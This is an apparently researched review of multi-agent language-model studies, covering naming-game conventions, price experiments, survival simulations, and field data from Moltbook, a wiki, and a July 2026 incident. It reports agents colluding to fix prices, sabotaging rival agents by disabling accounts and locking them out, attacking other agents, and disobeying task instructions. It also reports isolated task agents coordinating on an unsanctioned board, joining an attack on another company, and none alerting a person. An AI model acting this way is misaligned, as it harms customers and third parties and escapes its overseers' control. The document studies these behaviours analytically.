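Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. On its first move, a Llama 3.1 agent showed no detectable preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third move, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and each successful match then made M more common.

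The researchers call this a collective bias because a test of single agents without memories would miss it, though it does appear in a single agent that has the right memories. With two letters, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are only 4⁵, or 1,024, possible five-round memories, and a developer could test every one. A deployed agent's memory holds emails, prices and conversations, and nobody can list all the possible combinations, so a group trial may be the only practical test.

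The researchers also planted stubborn agents that always used the rival letter. With Llama 3, as few as 2% of the group, or one agent in 48, could overturn an established letter, while with Llama 2 it could take 67%. Experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%, which would not have predicted the result for either model.

### Do the models remember the game?

Barrie and Törnberg object that models may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. When they showed a model the prompt and asked about it, the model identified a coordination game and predicted that the players would quickly agree.

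Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked the models how many opponents they had, and every answer was one. The best-known strategy against one opponent is to stick with the first name that works. If every agent in a group did this, different pairs would get stuck on different names, and the group might never agree. Memorization also doesn't explain why a minority can overturn a name the group has settled on, or why Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned one even without stubborn agents.

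The reply is more persuasive about which name wins than about why any name wins. The collective bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the letters with random six-character strings, so the models could not have learned that preference from a textbook. But a model that has learned what coordination is will try to coordinate, whether or not it has memorized this particular game. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that memorization is a serious problem elsewhere. In their informal trials of the ultimatum game, most models' outputs gave the published literature as the basis for their choices.

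*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) studied large populations by replacing the running models with simple stand-ins that chose words with probabilities measured once from each model. Above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. The paper does not count this as a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently. It would make the behavior of a million identical agents easier to predict, since the outcome would follow from the model and the options. With a few dozen agents, or a mixture of models, the outcome depends more on how the early encounters go.

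### Sellers that don't compete

Price competition is closer to work that companies may hand to agents. Anthropic placed three to eight Claude agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers favour the cheapest. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so an investigator would have found no secret messages.

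Anthropic's account doesn't include the prompts, so it's unclear whether the agents were supposed to be human shopkeepers, AI systems or neither. This matters here because a model playing a shrewd trader might collude because the role calls for it.

Collusion can also be a sensible choice for any selfish seller. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same price and share the customers equally. A seller who undercuts the others by a penny gets nearly all the profit for one round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, there is no profit afterwards. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, staying in the cartel earns 1/*n* of the total profit per round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. It pays when

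1 / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Colluding pays better than cheating only if the game is likely enough to continue, with a probability of at least 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. Collusion above those values would only show that the agents understand the incentives. To find a habit peculiar to the models, researchers would have to lower the probability until cheating pays, see whether the agents still keep their prices up, and then have people play the same game.

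Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) covers more of a market, from searching and asking questions to negotiating and paying. Its agents represent AI agents, not human shoppers, and act for synthetic customers and businesses. The researchers measure how much the customers gain, how this compares with ideal agents and with markets without agents, and how easy the agents are to manipulate. None of these measures requires the agents to behave like people. The synthetic customers do need realistic preferences, because an agent that finds the best deal for an unrealistic customer may not do so for a real one.

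### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) make the most dramatic claims, in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, an agent-based simulation from the 1990s. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 at an energy source, and dies when it runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive and no indication of whether the agent is human or AI.

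In the harshest trial, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and nothing to eat. The table shows how often they attacked with the ordinary prompt and with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added.

| Model (none is current) | Ordinary prompt | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
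| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models | 0% | 0% |

One of the peaceful models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of the ordinary trials.

These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

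The paper interprets GPT-4o's calmer behaviour in the "game" as a sign that its attacks otherwise reflect a genuine survival instinct absorbed from human writing. But human writing also contains many survival stories, and a prompt about hunger, death and killing reads like the opening of one, so GPT-4o may have been continuing such a story. Or the extra sentence may have made it suspect a test and behave better. Dropping the word "kill" from the prompt made little difference in early trials, but the agents still read that they would die. A version in which a program merely stops running would better test whether the story is responsible.

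In another experiment, agents had to fetch a treasure within twenty steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When it led through deadly poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. The agents that disobeyed may have been avoiding death itself, or they may have disobeyed because an agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure. The researchers could separate these explanations by making the poison take effect only after the agent has picked up the treasure. An agent pursuing only the task should then walk through the poison.

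### Are agent societies a subject of their own?

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that groups like these deserve their own science, because they are neither just larger collections of agents nor simulations of human society. They propose four conditions for a society of AI agents. Its members have their own or their users' objectives, and can pursue them even against other members' interests. Common rules determine what members may do and see. Members decide for themselves how to act. Finally, enough of them interact for long enough to produce patterns that nobody could predict from the individual agents.

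A software team fails the test because its planner, programmer and reviewer all serve one goal. Automated trading programs fail because they carry out fixed strategies, so the real society is made up of the firms behind them. Lee and colleagues find no existing system that meets all four conditions. The agents in the naming game are interchangeable and have few options, and the pricing experiments usually have only two sellers. On Moltbook, a large social network for AI agents, outsiders can't tell how much users steer their agents.

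The argument against using human behavior as the standard is convincing. If one stubborn agent can redirect 47 others, an operator has a problem whether or not people would behave the same way. The definition of a society is less useful for safety, because three sellers that fix prices cost their customers money even if they are too few to be a society. Comparisons with people are still useful because they show which risks are new and which existing laws and institutions already handle.

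Lee and colleagues also conclude that safety depends partly on the rules of the places where agents meet. They cite an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues in which strict enforcement curbed collusion in a simulated market. A platform's owner can change such rules without retraining any models.

### From the laboratory to deployed agents

Agents in these games have no money to lose, so their only incentives are the ones written in the prompt, and they don't always follow those. While designing their prompt, Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner, as if the partner were an opponent. A forecast about shopping agents should therefore come from agents with real shopping instructions, tools and spending limits, not from a points game with a similar structure.

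Anthropic ran an experiment closer to real work, based on behaviour it had seen in deployment. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. The agents had ordinary coding tools and four hours. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for instance by disabling their accounts or running scripts that kept shutting down their programs. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

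This is a good reason to distrust predictions about new models based on results from old ones, including most of the results in this section. The experiments are still useful because researchers can rerun them with each new model. A trend over several generations of models is also better evidence about the next generation than a single result, although the trend may not continue.

Using many copies of one model is another common weakness. Anthropic found that copies often make the same choice even when they have countless options. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents that shared a limited system all flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had only 117 jobs accepted. Deployed agents will have different users, histories and developers, so they should vary more. But if one popular model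 runs thousands of companies' agents, an experiment that uses only copies of that model may be fairly realistic. An experiment should use the same mix of models as the population it is meant to forecast.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. The "game" sentence is only weak evidence of this, and asking the models doesn't settle it. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) describe being able to read language-model agents' messages and question them as a great advantage, but warn that the answers can be deceptive or incomplete. They recommend combining the answers with other evidence, such as the agents' actions and the files they leave behind. Researchers can also hide the usual signs of a test and compare the agents' behaviour with records from ordinary use.

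Najarro and colleagues also want researchers to state in advance what an experiment represents and which other systems its results should apply to. For a forecast about deployed agents, this means naming the models, instructions, tools and rules of the setting. The result should then pass a robustness audit, as a simulation of people should, including a test without the persona. It should also respond to changes that ought to matter, such as a higher penalty for cheating. To show that the group causes the problem, the experiment also needs agents that work alone with the same budget. Even a fair comparison can miss an effect of the group. In the laboratory, cooperating agents found about as many software flaws per token as independent ones, but Anderson points out that agents in the July 2026 break-in used exploits that others had posted and might have failed without them.

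If realistic agents fix prices in a single run, operators know that it can happen, but estimating how often it will happen takes many runs under conditions that resemble deployment. Even if the laboratory matches deployment perfectly, a failure that never occurs in 120 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/120, or 2.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, about 250 of 10,000 deployed groups of agents would fail.

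Researchers can only find out after deployment whether a controlled population behaves like the deployed agents. As with election forecasts, they should first record a prediction, such as how far pricing agents will raise prices above cost. They could then compare it with the marketplace's records and with prices in a similar market where people still set them.

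## What AI agents do together outside the laboratory

The largest public record of agents interacting outside an experiment comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People may only read, but in practice they have several ways to steer what the agents write.

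### How agents join and who steers them

An agent on Moltbook normally runs on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, and a second file, SKILL.md, contains Moltbook's instructions and suggestions. The software wakes the agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. The agent then browses the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again.

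An owner can also tell the agent what to post. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggests regular, scheduled posting, and a ratio above 1 suggests that a person intervened. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had a ratio above 1. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, although the press had treated stories such as the founding of a lobster-themed religion as signs of machine consciousness.

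The 15.3% figure is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts each time with probability *p*. Its ratio is √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts at half its check-ins has a ratio of 0.71 and falls in the undecided middle group, even though nobody intervened. Skipped check-ins can't raise the ratio above 1, but an interruption can. A single gap of 44 hours among twenty gaps of four hours is enough, so the calculation has to leave out the 44-hour shutdown that followed the discovery of the security flaw.

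Li treats that shutdown as a natural experiment. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. But owners had to log every agent back in, so the result may depend more on which owners were paying attention than on who wrote the posts.

Timing also can't show whether someone is steering an agent through its personality file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents' behaviour depended mainly on this file and little on social feedback. Some agents are allowed to edit their own file, and a few have drifted into hostile behaviour after doing so.

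### Eight months of posts and votes

A study first released in February 2026 compared Moltbook's overall patterns with those of human sites. Its October version, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents. The researchers excluded posts that spam bots had flooded with comments, which made up less than 1% of all posts but had attracted about half of the stored comments.

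| Measure | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post (tail exponent) | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit |
| Subscribers per community (tail exponent) | 2.40 | 1.86 on Reddit |
| Growth of upvotes with discussion size (power) | 0.79 | About 1 on Reddit |
| Growth of direct replies with discussion size (power) | 1.03 | About 1 on Reddit |
| Growth of a discussion as it ages | Slows roughly in proportion to age | The same on Twitter |

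The first two rows show how unevenly attention is distributed. On both Moltbook and Reddit, most posts get few comments and a handful get thousands, but Moltbook's higher exponent means that very large discussions are rarer there.

Voting differs more clearly between Reddit and Moltbook. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook (10 to the power 0.79). De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's popularity, controversial content or comments arriving late explained the difference, but none of them did, and the cause is still unknown.

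Discussions on Moltbook also don't get deeper as they gain comments. Among those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically has three levels and rarely more than seven.

The resemblances to human sites are weak evidence that the agents are socially like people, because a feed that keeps showing recently active posts can concentrate attention by itself. Some resemblances were also temporary. At launch, the number of comments per post followed a power-law curve, but over eight months another curve fitted better. Meanwhile, the number of weekly active agents fell by more than 90% from a peak of about 124,000.

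### Do the agents influence one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that socialization hardly emerges among the agents. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether each group moved closer to the most successful posts in the previous group and away from the least successful. The movement was about the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Agents' own posts also did not become more like another agent's post after they commented on it.

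The site also did not develop lasting leaders. The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 130 of 189 larger submolts, a language model identified at least one group of posts that followed a clear local convention. Agents also objected when others broke the conventions. On 9 February, agents published more than 356,000 posts in a fixed code format for creating a digital token, many of them in communities devoted to other subjects. Of 886 posts in those communities that discussed the token posts, 305 complained about them, including one that said "my feed is 90% JSON blobs".

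The studies disagree partly because Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, the day before the flood. They also measure different things. An agent that complains about spam and then returns to its usual subjects has reacted to others without changing in any lasting way. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, makes the similar point that what agents read can influence them even if they don't adopt a community's norms as their own.

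Feng and colleagues' evidence for lasting change is weaker. They report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. But if the large audience of the first weeks gave early posts more upvotes, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to come early, and most of its posts would come later even if upvotes had no effect on how much it posted. Posts within a submolt might also be similar because the agents' owners have similar interests.

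### Copying on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions began leaving one another questions and answers on a small German wiki that had not been built for them. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 of the wiki's edits, made under 1,201 self-chosen names, in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Each agent existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the pages. The wiki kept every version of its pages, so researchers can reconstruct what an agent could have seen before it wrote.

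The agents chose pages, names and wording roughly in proportion to what was in view. If two in ten recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it as well. For wording, the researchers write the chance of choosing form A over form B as

*P*(A) = μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) · ρ

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page. The term μ<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and μ<sub>B</sub> is the reverse. For example, agents called the fourth question either "R4" or "#4". Those that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. If the reverse chance is 4%, a page on which 80% of the labels are "R4" leads the next agent to write it with probability 0.05 + 0.91 · 0.8, or about 78%.

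Copying alone can also produce crowded pages. In a simulation, each newcomer either created a page or picked one at random from the last hundred edits, regardless of quality. In the end, 2.8% of the simulated pages had at least twenty agents, compared with 3.1% of the real ones.

The logs don't show what the agents read. Agents on the same page also often had the same task, so they might have written alike without copying. But shared tasks poorly explain the labels invented on the wiki, which a newcomer was unlikely to produce without having seen them. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population. They have data to support this for pages, names and wording, but did not test whether a wrong answer would spread as easily.

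The wiki agents seem far more impressionable than those on Moltbook, perhaps because they arrived with no history on the site and had to make themselves understood quickly. A Moltbook agent starts every visit with its owner's description of its personality.

### A crowd among agents with separate tasks

The evaluation organisation METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 task agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on another company (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

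In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) uses disaster research to interpret this episode and the one on the wiki. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, had previously studied how people used Twitter and WhatsApp in emergencies. The table lists the main comparisons for July.

| Pattern | People in a crisis | Task agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised channel | Use whatever still works when the usual channels fail | Turned a shared system into a place to leave messages |
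| Emergent group | Form groups that did not exist before and later dissolve | Divided up work, with one agent directing hundreds of others for a time |
| Norms | Settle on a common hashtag | Adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO |
| Costly acts | Help strangers at their own expense | Risked ending their own runs to get information for the others |
| False shared belief | Pass on rumours because they trust the source | Agreed that the grader would check how they had reached their answers, which it did not |

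The false belief came from a document about the test, and agents then confirmed it to one another. Some agents had begun signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. As Simon points out, a signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. A group can therefore coordinate well while being wrong about its situation and acting outside its authority.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents in the group that called the attack unethical and declined to take part. According to Simon's summary of METR's findings, however, such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. A few agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

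### Likeness, inheritance or the task

Simon's comparison could mean that the agents merely resembled a human crowd, that they had learned to behave like one from human writing, or that the task led them to behave that way.

The likeness is real but selective, because Simon started with behaviour that investigators had already found striking and looked for matching concepts. That method is bound to find more matches than mismatches. One mismatch is that people in a disaster have usually lost a channel they were allowed to use, whereas these agents never had one. Another is that a shared hashtag can express solidarity, and Simon found no evidence that the agents' signals did. "Altruism" is the least certain match, because an agent's statement that it is helping its peers may not reflect what caused the action.

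Agents almost certainly inherited some of their behaviour from training, since the models learned from forums and wikis full of usernames, replies and appeals for help. It is much harder to show that they inherited a script for behaving in a crisis. In the wiki data, habits such as capitalisation seem to have come partly from the model, while agents took newly coined labels mostly from the page. Training may still have given agents the tendency to copy conventions they first met on the page.

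There is more direct evidence that the task had an effect. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Part of the difference may be because agents stuck on them had more time to write. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run, and believes it began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together.

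Simon suspects that a pressing shared task also explains why these agents cooperated more than those on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* reports that most Moltbook agents never return to their own threads. But the two populations also differed in their models, training and instructions. A shared task isn't enough by itself. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of tests that agents can pass only by pooling information, where the agents talked a great deal but groups of fifty or more solved none of the hardest tasks.

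The evidence so far suggests that the task and the training explain more of the agents' behavior than an inherited script for responding to crises does, although the agents used forms of cooperation learned from people. A better test would give identical agents the same permitted message board and vary only whether their tasks can be solved. If agents gather only around impossible tasks, developers should teach them to stop and report those tasks, but that won't be enough if they also gather around solvable ones.

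The division between task-solving and world-simulation systems also doesn't fully cover this episode. OpenAI had deployed these agents separately and only to solve tasks, so there was no team whose conduct anyone could have tested beforehand, and nobody had designed a population to study. Lee and colleagues would not call agents a society if they meet through improvised channels without shared rules, but these agents began to make their own rules.

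### What field records can't separate

Laboratory studies had already shown that groups of agents can settle on conventions no designer chose. Field records show that something similar happens when nobody sets up a game, and that it can have victims. They also cover situations researchers would probably not have planned, such as a wiki whose population was almost entirely new.

Observational studies of agents are much worse than laboratory experiments at identifying causes. If two agents in a philosophy forum on Moltbook both start writing about consciousness, one may have influenced the other, their owners may share an interest, or both may be following the platform's suggestions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis of Moltbook, cites the result that observational data on a network cannot normally separate influence from the tendency of similar members to connect. In a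 laboratory, researchers can test for influence by randomly assigning what each agent reads.

The wiki comes closest to such an experiment, and researchers could complete it by showing copies of one agent different versions of the same page. If the agents' choice of wording still followed how common each wording was on the page, copying would be the cause. The result would hold for that model and task, while Moltbook's mix of owners and instructions is closer to what a public platform has to manage.

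Field research is also limited by what researchers can access. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable, and worked under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. Anyone can check the wiki analysis, but only because four researchers and the wiki's operator preserved the edits.
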